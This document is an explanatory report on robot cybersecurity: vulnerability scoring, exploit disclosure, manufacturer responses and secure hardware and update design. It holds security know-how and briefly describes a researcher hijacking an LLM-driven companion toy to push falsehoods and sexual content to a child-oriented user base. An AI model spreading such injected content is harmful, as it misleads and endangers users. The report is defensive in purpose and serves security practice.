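CVSS 3.1 has no base metric for injury. An office printer with a Bluetooth flaw would also score 7.3 if it had the same eight base metric values, even though it can't move and collide with people.

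CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, partly addresses this. Whoever scores a flaw can record a danger to people, using categories that Rapid7 (2023) traces to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. This entry does not change the score. The robot's owner can separately record a safety impact that does, according to the list of new features in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. A police force could therefore give a flaw in its robot dog a higher score than a laboratory that keeps the same model behind a fence.

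This division of work is sensible because the owner knows where the robot operates, but it relies on owners doing their own scoring. FIRST notes that manufacturers and public databases typically supply only the base score, and few people who buy a robot lawnmower will adjust it.

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed putting safety into the base score. The team came from Alias Robotics and IOActive, which both gain when robot flaws look serious. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) extends CVSS 3.0 and adds a safety value, H, to the impact formula:

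Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) + 1.2 × H]

C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. H is 0 for no danger or unknown danger, 0.15 for danger to the surroundings and 0.35 for danger to people. Danger to the surroundings therefore adds about 1.2 points and danger to people adds about 2.7, up to the maximum score of 10. With AHA!'s other choices unchanged, CVE-2025-35027 would rise from 7.3 to 8.5 for danger to the surroundings or to 10 for danger to people.

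RVSS makes two other changes. It distinguishes a robot that anyone can touch, such as one in an airport, from one in a restricted or isolated area. It also raises the score as a flaw gets older, to penalise manufacturers that leave it unrepaired. The team compared the two systems on four examples:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Robotis educational robots accept commands without authentication | 9.1 | 7.7 |
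| An attacker on a nearby network can run commands on a VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| A memory error lets an attacker change protected settings on Universal Robots' arms | 10 | 10 |
| A ROS 2 communication program never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

The first result is an improvement, because these robots are mostly toys and an attacker would typically need to get into someone's home to add the wireless link that makes a remote attack possible. The VGo result is less convincing. The paper says this robot poses little danger to people or surroundings, yet its flaw gets the same 10 as one in an industrial arm. The ROS 2 bug gets 5.9 because the scorers assumed it could endanger people on some robot they didn't name. A system that gives so many flaws the top score, or bases a score on a guess, doesn't help an owner decide which flaw to fix first.

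RVSS has also found little use outside the company that promoted it. Alias Robotics' *Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* uses it to rate entries, but a 2023 snapshot shows that the company's code for calculating the scores had not changed since March 2020. Even the company's own CVE entries used the standard system, CVSS. GCVE (2020) records one for a robot flaw with a CVSS 3.0 score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CVSS 3.1 for the 38 flaws in their 2026 tests, and UniPwn's entries use the same version. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists a later G1 flaw as "high" under CVSS 4.0.

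For now, it is probably most practical to publish the ordinary CVSS score and add a plain sentence about physical harm. For UniPwn, that sentence could say that anyone within Bluetooth range can take control of a walking robot. Owners would learn more from that sentence than from whether the score is 7.3 or 8.8.

### Publishing an attack that works

Makris and Finisterre published a description of the attack, a program that carries it out on all four models, and an Android app, when no fix existed.

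Hackaday gives the usual defence of going public when a manufacturer doesn't act, which is that it tells owners about the danger and how to reduce it. The timing partly supports going public. Four months of private contact had produced no fix for these robots, but the manufacturer issued a statement within nine days of publication. A working attack also lets outsiders check a manufacturer's claim that it has repaired a flaw.

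But these arguments support publishing the flaw more strongly than publishing the program. Owners had few ways to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, then told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Most owners can't do that, while a ready-made program lets people with little skill attack their robots. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots. That makes a large outbreak less likely, but it doesn't help an owner whose robot is in a public place.

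A reporter could instead publish the type of flaw, the affected models, the protective steps and a video, and give the program only to people who need to test a fix. The UniPwn researchers had done part of this on 5 September, when they shared the app with testers in a password-protected file. If they had stopped there, Unitree would have faced much the same publicity.

Withholding the attack program protects owners less than it once did, because AI can rebuild an attack from a description. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced working attacks for published CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 each. Reproducing an attack on a robot would often cost more, since someone needs the hardware to test it, but secrecy may still delay attackers by a few weeks at most.

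At the end of the log, Makris adopts a harsher policy of publishing any further Unitree flaws without telling the company first. The frustration is understandable after several years of ignored reports. But owners bear most of the risk, and they had no part in the dispute. The policy also doesn't account for any improvement by Unitree, which repaired its cloud service in 2026 before Laflamme published the newer G1 attack.

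### Whether robot flaws need CVE numbers

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws in the Hookii, Hypershell and HOBOT robots, although they thought most of them would qualify. They argue that the CVE system does little to get products repaired and mainly gives researchers a credential. They point out that 93.4% of new entries went unanalysed for months in 2024, and that the US government let the catalogue's funding contract lapse in April 2025. They also say that AI now finds flaws faster than the catalogue can record them. A manufacturer such as Hypershell, which refused their reports, is not obliged to respond to a flaw because it has a CVE number.

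UniPwn's entries partly support the complaint about analysis. NVD's *CVE-2025-60250 Detail* (2025), the US government's page for the shared key, showed no NVD score when the entry was new. NVD marked its analysis of MITRE's entry for the unchecked input "deferred". But the CVE numbers, which are issued separately from the analysis, came within a week of publication.

The refusal is also a change of position for Alias Robotics, which is authorised to issue CVE numbers and did so for robot flaws in 2020. When it announced that role, the company wrote that disclosure through official channels "adds value" to security research. The backlog at NVD would not have stopped the company from numbering flaws within its remit.

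Robot developers had a similar argument in 2019, when Alias Robotics launched its separate database. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, one participant asked what was wrong with the CVE system and how a 90-day delay could work if people reported flaws to the new database as public posts. Joe (2019) replied that CVE had few robot flaws because people had not submitted them, and that his team had opened three entries for ROS packages that year. He preferred CVE because people could reuse their existing tools and procedures.

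A company with 20 kinds of connected machine will not read 20 researchers' papers, but it can search one catalogue of flaws by manufacturer and model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reproduces the Unitree entry, including the affected firmware versions, for readers in Spain. A regulator can also use CVE numbers to ask a manufacturer which flaws it has repaired. Without them, the two may not agree on which flaw they are discussing.

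The people who found the 38 flaws did not create such entries for them. A Hookii mower owner who searches the catalogue may therefore find nothing and conclude that the mower is safe. Requesting the numbers would not have made Hypershell accept the reports, but a reporter can warn a manufacturer's customers without its cooperation.

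## How manufacturers respond and how a fleet gets fixed

A warning helps owners protect themselves, but the flaw remains until the manufacturer fixes it. The fix then has to reach thousands of robots already sold, including some that are switched off in a shed and some that their owners keep offline.

### From report to repair

A manufacturer that receives a credible report has seven things to do:

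1. Acknowledge the report, name a contact and say when the finder will next hear something.
2. Reproduce the attack on the company's own robots, and check every other model and firmware version that shares the code.
3. Contain the danger from the cloud where possible, for example by cancelling a leaked login or switching off the service that the attack uses.
4. Patch the firmware, and test that a robot running the new version still moves, stops and charges properly.
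5. Tell owners which version has the fix, how to check which version they have, and what to do until the fix arrives.
6. Confirm the fix by asking the finder, or another outsider, to repeat the attack on an updated robot.
7. Credit the finder and, if the company runs a bounty programme, pay.

Some flaws also start a legal clock, because the manufacturer has to warn the authorities within a set time.

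Companies' published policies differ in how much they promise when someone reports a flaw. UBTech, which called IOActive's robot video "sensationalistic" in 2017, now aims to release a patch within 90 days of confirming a flaw, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The target is useful, but UBTech decides when it has confirmed the flaw and so when the 90 days begin. Boston Dynamics promises in *Vulnerability Reporting* to respond "in a timely manner" and asks researchers not to disrupt or compromise robots or data that they don't own. The testers who opened Hypershell's support mailbox would have broken that rule if the mailbox had belonged to Boston Dynamics.

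### Why a cloud fix arrives first

Each Shark vacuum logs in to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, and a policy in the manufacturer's account there sets out what the holder of that certificate may do. The policy was so broad that one vacuum could send commands to others. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja, the manufacturer, could fix this by narrowing the policy, without new firmware. The server would then refuse the forbidden command for every vacuum, whatever software it runs, so even a vacuum that had been switched off for months would be protected when its owner turned it on.

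A firmware fix has to reach each robot separately. The robot must be switched on, connected, charged and standing still, and then download the new version and restart. Manufacturers also tend to release firmware to one batch of robots at a time, since a bad update sent to every robot at once could disable the whole fleet.

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robot lawnmowers and finishes fixing a security flaw in November, when 7,000 of them are already in winter storage. If the fix is made on the company's cloud servers, it protects all 10,000 that day. If it requires new firmware, at most 3,000 can get it then, and the other 7,000 come out of storage in spring with the old version. Those mowers can't be attacked over a network while they are off, but each has to go online with the flaw still present to download the update.

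One flaw may also need several firmware fixes. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, from the US agency CISA, lists seven affected models and product lines with five different fixed versions between them. One of the flaws was that the robots did not properly check the code they downloaded, so an attacker could send them malicious updates. Owners therefore had to get the fix through the same flawed update channel. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Unitree robots, which lets someone alter a firmware update and have the robot accept it. As of 26 February 2026, it appeared to affect every robot the company sold.

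Industrial arms can take even longer to update. Universal Robots puts new software on its support site, and the customer has to install it. In a factory, that means stopping the arm and probably checking its safety settings before restarting production.

A cloud fix can't stop an attack over Bluetooth or the owner's network unless some step of the attack passes through the manufacturer's servers. Owners also can't check whether the fix has been applied, because the robot's settings page doesn't show the server's software version. DJI's first patch for the Romo missed some servers, and customers had no way of noticing.

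### Unitree after UniPwn

Unitree handled its next serious report much better than it had handled UniPwn. In October 2025, a month after the UniPwn researchers published with no fix available, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, bought a Go2 robot dog with their own money. They found two ways to run programs on it with root access. One used the robot's internal messages, which had no authentication. The other used the phone app, which stored ready-made actions that the robot would carry out even if someone had altered them. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, gives a dated account of what followed:

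| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Laflamme asks Unitree's security address how to report a flaw. |
| 30 October | Unitree replies, receives the details and asks for a test on newer firmware. The message attack fails there, and the researchers find the app attack the same day. |
| 6–7 November | The confidential report appears on X. The researchers take it down, and the person who posted the link removes the post. |
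| 10 November | Unitree reproduces the message attack. |
| 18 November | Unitree reproduces the app attack. |
| 19 November | Unitree opens its security response centre, a website for reporting flaws. |
| 30 December | Unitree says that it has released one fix and is working on another. |
| 24 February 2026 | Unitree releases firmware 1.1.13. |
| 27 February | Laflamme publishes both flaws. |

The leak in November could have done serious damage, because the report described attacks that still worked. Laflamme had given the link only to Unitree. A researcher at a Chinese security laboratory then posted it, apparently without realising it was confidential. Laflamme considers the post an honest mistake, but somebody had passed on a link that should have stayed inside the company. Laflamme and Unitree moved from email to Telegram afterwards.

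The December entry confusingly gives the app flaw's CVE number both to the fix Unitree had released and to the one still in progress. The security company VulnCheck reserved the numbers only on 20 February, so Laflamme must have added them to the entry later and could easily have pasted the wrong one. Unitree patched the app flaw on 24 February, which suggests that the fix still in progress in December was for the app flaw and the released one was for the message flaw. But Unitree might also have fixed the app flaw in two stages. Laflamme did not retest the December fix, so the timeline doesn't show which explanation is right.

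Some Go2 owners may never get a fix for the message flaw. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave the flaw in the education version, because developers buy that version to send the robot their own commands. Those owners have to control who can join the robot's network instead.

Firmware 1.1.13 came 118 days after Laflamme's first email. That is hardly faster than in the UniPwn case, where Unitree said on day 138 that it had completed most of the fixes. But communication improved. Unitree replied within a day, reproduced both attacks, and released the patch three days before publication, so owners had a fix available before the attacks became public. Laflamme describes the security team as prompt and respectful, but stretched extremely thin.

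### What the two G1 fixes closed

The pattern held in 2026, when Laflamme found the two G1 attacks he published on 27 August as UniBLEed. One starts over Bluetooth and originally relied on getting another owner's key from Unitree's cloud. The other uses a flaw in the robot's chatbot service and needs only a connection to the robot's network. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's timeline, in which Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud between 1 July and 6 August. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published the attacks.

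Publishing before the firmware was ready carried less risk than it had with UniPwn, because the cloud check had already stopped the attack that most owners needed to fear. It also broke the robot-to-robot spread as Laflamme had demonstrated it. The Hacker News sets out what remained possible at that point, which gives the following picture:

| Attacker | After the cloud fix | After firmware 1.5.5.0 |
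|---|---|---|
| A stranger in Bluetooth range with any Unitree account | Blocked | Blocked |
| Someone in range whose account is linked to that robot, or who already has its key | Still possible | Reportedly blocked |
| Someone on the robot's network who uses the chatbot flaw | Still possible | Unclear |

An attacker who had collected keys before July could therefore have kept using them until each robot updated. The last row is unclear because the report of the new firmware describes it as blocking "the chain", which may or may not include the separate chatbot attack.

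As of 4 December, Laflamme still had not tested version 1.5.5.0, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Owners would also have had trouble learning that this version existed. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected but gives no fixed version. INCIBE last changed its copy of the record on 28 August, before the new firmware came out. That same day, The Hacker News found no fixed version in Unitree's guidance and asked the company directly.

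Reports differ on how much Unitree paid. Paganini quotes a payment of $5,000 on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chatbot attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote in December that the work had earned Laflamme $6,700. The extra $1,700 could be a later payment or a reward for other flaws, but there is no public breakdown to confirm either. For these two attacks, the $5,000 figure is safer to cite because the payment is dated and the amount for each attack is given.

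Either sum is modest. Laflamme spent about three months on a robot that costs around $20,000, so a researcher who had to buy one would have lost money. A bounty of this size rewards people who already have access to a robot and would have looked for flaws anyway, but it probably won't attract many new researchers.

### Yarbo's remote-access backdoor

Yarbo, which makes robot lawnmowers, had to remove access it had built for its own support staff. Andreas Makris, one of the UniPwn researchers, contacted the company on 12 April 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* describes the hidden service he found, which offered root access over the internet. Owners could not switch it off, and it survived factory resets and ordinary updates. The service required a login, but the robots all used the same one.

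Yarbo first tried to assure Makris that nobody could abuse this access, according to The Verge's *Yarbo robot lawn mower hack remote control camera access mqtt* (2026). Makris published his findings on 7 May, 25 days after first contact and far short of the usual 90. In a statement the next day, Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann called the core findings accurate and admitted that the company's first reply "did not adequately reflect the seriousness" of the issues. He added that the company had already switched off the remote connections (Yarbo, 2026).

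The full repair took longer and came in stages:

| Stage | What Yarbo did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of 8 May | Switched off the remote connections and reset the robots' root passwords | Each firmware update had been restoring the default password |
| First progress report | Retired the shared root passwords, revoked the remote-access logins and removed fixed logins from the phone app | Robots still shared some logins |
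| Second progress report | Gave each robot its own certificate and limited each user to robots they own or have permission to use | Robots without firmware 3.13.11 and phones without app version 3.18.6 |

A containment measure such as changing a password can fail if the firmware isn't changed to match. According to The Verge, Yarbo's updates restored the old default password, so an owner who had changed it lost that protection at the next update. Yarbo says in its first progress report that it no longer uses the old passwords when it sets up robots.

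Removing the shared login from the app would not have been enough either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) explains that Yarbo's cloud checked whether a login was valid but not which robots it covered. Anyone with an ordinary customer's login could therefore follow every Yarbo robot in the world and command any of them by its serial number. Yarbo closed this gap in the second stage. DJI's Romo had the same gap.

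The public record of that repair is inconsistent. Markus Lassfolk of the Swedish security firm Truesec had separately reported flaws in Yarbo's app and cloud to CISA, which published them on 11 June in *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-10557*, the catalogue entry for one of them, says the server would start checking permissions with an update in May. INCIBE's entry of 12 June still described those checks as missing. Either the work ran late or the descriptions were out of date when they appeared. MITRE's entry told owners to install app version 3.17.4, while Yarbo's second report specifies 3.18.6, so an owner who followed only the catalogue would have installed too old a version.

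Yarbo also changed its plan for the backdoor. In his statement, Kohlmann proposed to keep remote access but require the owner's permission and record each use. Within days he promised to remove it and let owners choose whether to install it, as Hollister (2026) reported in *Yarbo remove robot lawn mower backdoor*. The two progress reports describe cancelled logins and disabled connections on Yarbo's servers. They don't mention the promised choice, so it is unclear whether the remote-access software has been removed from the mowers or is still installed with nothing to connect to.

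Owners who had taken their mowers offline for safety had to reconnect them to receive the firmware. Yarbo told them they could wait until it announced the update, connect briefly, and go back offline, and that staying offline would not affect their warranty. Other manufacturers could give the same advice.

### Six responses compared

The table shows what was publicly known in early December 2026:

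| Manufacturer | First contact | Reply | Fix | Notice to owners | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypershell (exoskeleton) | After the testers had finished | Refused to accept vulnerability reports | None known | None known | Possibly all 12 flaws |
| SharkNinja (vacuums) | By March 2026 | Acknowledged the report in March | Cloud fix on 20 July | Statement to a review site on 24 July | Any Wi-Fi passwords that intruders copied earlier |
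| Ghost Robotics (Vision 60 robot dog) | Not public | Not public | None reported | Through INCIBE's advisories | Three flaws from 2026, and perhaps three from 2025 |
| Energize Lab (Eiliko toy) | By October 2026 | Would not answer reporters' questions | Unconfirmed | None known | Unclear |
| Yarbo (lawnmowers) | 12 April 2026 | Dismissive, then an apology on 8 May | Cloud and firmware, in stages | Public statement and two progress reports | Mowers that have not updated |
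| Universal Robots (industrial arms) | Not public; through CISA and CERT/CC, a US coordination centre | Cooperated | Software version 5.25.1 | Advisory on 11 May 2026 | Arms that have not updated |

**Universal Robots** gave owners the most useful information. A flaw in its robot arms, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach a particular control service on the arms' network run commands on an arm's computer without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) names the fixed version, credits Vera Mens of the security company Claroty with finding the flaw, and tells customers who can't update immediately to switch the service off or restrict it to trusted machines. In 2017, the company had responded to IOActive's findings by citing its safety certification.

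The company is right that firewalls normally keep these arms off the internet. But Mens told SecurityWeek that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so someone who gets into one machine may be able to reach every arm (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*). As of 30 October, the tracking service OffSeq had no evidence of any attacks.

Even here, the first catalogue entry contained a serious mistake. It listed 5.21.1 as the first safe version, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) repeated the error on 8 May. GCVE (2026) gives the correct version, 5.25.1, in a record updated on 11 May. A factory running version 5.22 could have read the early entry and concluded that it didn't need to update. Owners should therefore take the version number from the manufacturer's advisory where there is one.

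**SharkNinja** had a much easier repair but took much longer. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* reports that the company acknowledged tokay0's report in March but had not fixed the flaw when the researcher published on 13 July, after the usual 90 days had passed. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the fix came a week later. SharkNinja may have been preparing it during those four months, since a careless change to the policy could have cut off working vacuums. But because it finished the repair within a week of publicity, it would need to explain why it hadn't done so earlier.

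In Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. tokay0 also recorded the flaw as patched, which is better evidence than the company's statement alone. But the attack could expose the owner's Wi-Fi password, and a new cloud policy doesn't protect a password that someone has already copied, so a cautious owner could change theirs.

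**Ghost Robotics** is hard to judge because the only public evidence comes from third parties. Armed forces and security teams use its robot dog, the Vision 60. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published in October, described three flaws, including one that let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more in a different software version. One let anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it without a login, and another let an attacker cut off the operator and stop them from regaining control. Both advisories state that no solution had been reported.

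That wording allows for a fix that INCIBE hasn't heard about, since a manufacturer with military customers might well send them updates privately. The repair may also have come later, because INCIBE had not revised its catalogue entry for the missing login since 27 July, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026). But a police force that owns a Vision 60 can't find out from public documents whether its robot is safe, and should ask the company in writing.

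**Energize Lab** exposed the most intimate data. Its Eiliko robots are small companion toys that talk through a language model. Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the Romo flaw, could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eilikos. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge, reports that the data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

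Azdoufal could also change what the toy said. He made the reporter's Eiliko insist that the Earth was flat and, in a later test, give sexually explicit orders. He believed an attacker could do the same to the whole fleet at once. According to the headline of Boero (2026), *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, the toy had promised to keep its users' secrets. A parent deciding whether to unplug it needed to know whether the access was closed, but Energize Lab would not answer questions.

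**Hypershell**'s refusal to accept reports is the simplest failure in the table. Testers found 12 flaws in its exoskeleton and had nowhere to send them. Refusing a report leaves the flaw in place, removes the company's best chance to fix it before anyone else finds out, and gives the researchers little reason to wait before publishing.

### Good and bad handling

An owner can judge a manufacturer's response by whether it gives them something to act on, such as "Install version 5.25.1, and until then switch off this service." By that test Universal Robots did better than Unitree, because in late August G1 owners had no official advisory telling them which version they needed. Unitree had the warmer relationship with its researcher, Laflamme, but his praise is about how the company treated him, and he had received money from it.

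An accurate first answer matters almost as much. Yarbo switched off the remote connections within a day of publication, without new firmware, so it could have done so nearly four weeks earlier. The company seems to have lacked someone who could read a technical report and recognise how serious the problem was. DJI made a related mistake when it told The Verge that the Romo was fixed, half an hour before Azdoufal showed that it wasn't. DJI could have avoided this by first asking him to repeat the attack.

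Manufacturers skip outside checks of their fixes more often than any other step. tokay0 recorded the Shark fix as complete, and Azdoufal lost his access to DJI's robots. For Unitree's Go2 and G1 patches, Yarbo's new permissions and Universal Robots' new version, the public evidence comes mainly from the manufacturers. These fixes may all work, but AHA! found in October 2025 that Unitree's recent updates had left one UniPwn flaw in place.

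Handling flaw reports well doesn't make a robot secure. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 exploited the same Wi-Fi setup process that UniPwn had a year earlier. Both sets of Ghost Robotics flaws include missing authentication. When the same kind of mistake keeps recurring, the company needs to change how it designs robots as well as how it handles reports.

These cases can't show what share of manufacturers respond well. They became public because a researcher found something serious and then published it, often after a dispute. The news may never cover a company that quietly fixes a flaw and thanks the finder, or one that ignores a report from someone who then gives up. A few people also account for much of the evidence, so the table partly reflects which robots they happened to buy. Makris worked on both UniPwn and Yarbo, Azdoufal on both DJI and Energize Lab, and Laflamme on both the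 Go2 and the G1.

The robot flaw database, in which about half of the records have confirmed fixes, covers far more cases, but it too contains only flaws that someone chose to look for and disclose. South Korea's consumer watchdog came closer to a fair sample in September 2025, when it tested six brands of robot vacuum. Samsung and LG did well, while three Chinese models had serious flaws, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. These results are weak evidence about humanoids or industrial arms, and the test did not measure how manufacturers respond to reported flaws. Measuring that would require choosing the robots before knowing whether they had flaws, reporting any flaws to every manufacturer in the same way, and repeating each attack after 90 days.

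## Designing the hardware and firmware

To stop repeating the same kinds of mistake, a manufacturer can make its robots secure by design, which means building in protection from the start and turning it on by default. Hardware matters most because a manufacturer can rarely change it after the sale. For example, a robot built without secure storage for secret keys will probably never have it.

### Before the operating system starts

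Several programs run before a robot's operating system does. Pen Test Partners' *A dive into the Rockchip bootloader* describes their order on Rockchip processors, the family that the G1 uses. Code built permanently into the chip runs first and loads a small program from the robot's storage. That program loads a larger one, called a bootloader, which starts Linux. An update or an attacker can rewrite everything after the built-in code.

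With secure boot, each program checks the next one before running it. The built-in code uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature on the small program, which then checks the bootloader, and so on. Nothing checks the built-in code, so it is the root of trust. If one stage skips its check, an attacker can replace the next program and everything it loads.

Secure boot wouldn't have prevented UniPwn, because a genuine but flawed program still has a valid signature. But an attacker who gained root access that way would find it harder to alter the system software permanently, because the robot wouldn't run the altered parts after a restart.

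The G1 teardown doesn't establish how well the robot's secure boot works. Mayoral-Vilches rates the issue critical because Rockchip has published little about secure boot on the robot's RK3588 processor and because outside engineers found gaps in one component. Another flaw listed in the teardown lets someone run code before the checks begin, but only with certain bootloader versions, and the teardown doesn't establish that the G1 had one of them. These are concerns about the chip, not demonstrated attacks on the robot. Rockchip releases most of its data sheets only under confidentiality agreements, so a robot manufacturer should get the secure boot documentation before choosing the chip.

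### A separate key for each robot

A robot needs a secret key to prove its identity to a server. If every robot has the same key, an attacker who takes one robot apart can get the key for the whole fleet.

The G1 encrypted its configuration files in two layers. The outer layer used the same 128-bit key in every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner layer also used identifiers from each robot's hardware, and more than 500 attempts to decrypt it failed. However, it resisted these attempts partly because Unitree had hidden the formula. The formula's inputs included the network address, which is not secret, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call part of the method "predictable" in their shorter paper.

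A stronger design gives each robot a random key and keeps it in a protected chip, which uses the key to answer a server's challenge but never releases it. An attacker with root access could still misuse the robot's identity while controlling it, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The teardown found no such chip in the G1. The login key that Alias Robotics' agent found on the robot was in an ordinary file, which any program could also overwrite. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a similar mistake almost a year later. One of the weaknesses behind the G1's chatbot attack was a fixed key that every program could read. Restricting which programs can access a key file requires no new hardware.

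Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B+ and praised the robot for having no built-in secrets, although the same report describes a key that is identical in every unit. The praise for passwords that change each time the robot starts is more justified, since a stolen password soon stops working. Unitree seems to have put more effort into hiding its configuration files than into protecting its keys.

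### Debug ports

Engineers use debug ports to load software and read a chip's memory while they develop a robot. If a port stays enabled after the robot is sold, anyone who opens the case may be able to do the same.

These ports are a risk even though very few of the flaws in the new robot database require touching the hardware. An attacker can buy a robot, open it at home, and look for secrets or flaws that work on other people's robots. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how researchers inspected Unitree's hardware and extracted its firmware as a step toward attacks that worked over the internet. An open port is therefore most dangerous when the robots in a fleet share keys.

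The G1's plug-in connectors let a technician swap a part quickly, but someone could also use them to insert a malicious device between two boards. Several important chips had no packaging that would reveal tampering.

A manufacturer can permanently disable a debug port at the factory, which suits a cheap window-cleaning robot that nobody will repair at chip level. For a humanoid, it makes more sense to lock the port with a key unique to each robot, so a service centre can open one without gaining access to the rest. The manufacturer also has to remove debugging features from the software. Besides Hookii's open debugging service, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a debug mode in Hypershell exoskeletons sold to customers. A factory test could try every port and service on a finished robot and hold back any robot that responds.

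### One update, from the manufacturer to the robot

Suppose a manufacturer wants to move its robots from firmware version 12 to version 13.

1. The manufacturer runs the finished file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
2. It signs the hash, the robot model and the version number with a private key. That key stays on a protected machine, away from the server that distributes updates.
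3. The robot downloads the file into spare storage and calculates the hash itself. It then uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature matches this hash, model and version. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it from a robot.
4. The robot compares the version with a counter that can only go up. The counter stands at 12, so the robot accepts version 13. It would refuse version 11, even with a genuine signature, because that version may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.
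5. The robot installs version 13 alongside version 12 and restarts. If the new version doesn't start or fails a self-test, the robot returns to version 12. If it works, the counter rises to 13.

If the counter rose before the test, a faulty version 13 could leave the robot with no version it was allowed to run. Once the counter has risen, though, the owner can't go back to version 12, even if the robot now walks badly. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by raising the counter only for updates that fix security flaws.

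Hypershell's exoskeleton had only a 16-bit checksum in place of the hash and signature. This is decent protection against a bad connection, because a randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the right checksum. If 1,000 exoskeletons each received a damaged file, the chance that any of them would accept it would be about 1.5%.

A checksum doesn't stop an attacker from replacing a file, because anyone can calculate the matching checksum without a secret. A longer one wouldn't help by itself, since someone who can replace the file can also replace an unsigned 256-bit hash. HOBOT's window cleaner had the same weakness in its Bluetooth commands, which used a check of only 8 bits.

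| What the robot receives | Checksum only | Signature only | Signature and version counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file damaged during download | Almost always refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A file that an attacker has altered | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A genuine old version with a known flaw | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A malicious new version, signed with the manufacturer's stolen key | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

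The last row shows why the private key needs careful protection. The root of trust should also hold a spare public key, so that the manufacturer can cancel a stolen key and keep sending updates.

An encrypted update still needs to be signed. Unitree encrypted its updates, but according to NVD, attackers could still alter them because the key material was available. With a signature, the robot never holds the secret key that an attacker would need to forge one. When NVD's record appeared in February 2026, no one had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner noticing.

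### Flaws in the root of trust

A manufacturer can't update code that is permanently built into a chip. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in the built-in start-up code of two generations of iPhone processor. An attacker needs physical access to exploit it. Robot designers should therefore keep built-in code as small as they can and test it especially carefully before production.

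Even a design that many experts have examined can have flaws. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). NCC Group (2023) assessed its security for Microsoft. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI models had found a previously undisclosed flaw in Caliptra (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). The flaw was a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as software breaking the implicit rules for how it should work. The faulty code may be newer than the 2023 assessment, so the assessment didn't necessarily miss it.

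Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the flaw is now patched. A patch to a chip design protects chips made from the corrected version. If the mistake was in a permanent part, chips made before the patch would still have it. Caliptra is not a robot component, so the case is a warning about roots of trust in general and doesn't mean that robots were exposed.

NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* describes another Caliptra flaw, published in August 2026, that let an attacker who already controlled part of the system change firmware after Caliptra had correctly checked its signature. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) gives it a medium severity score of 5.7. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Anthropic reported. A robot can avoid this kind of mistake by copying the update into memory that no other program can change, then checking and running that copy.

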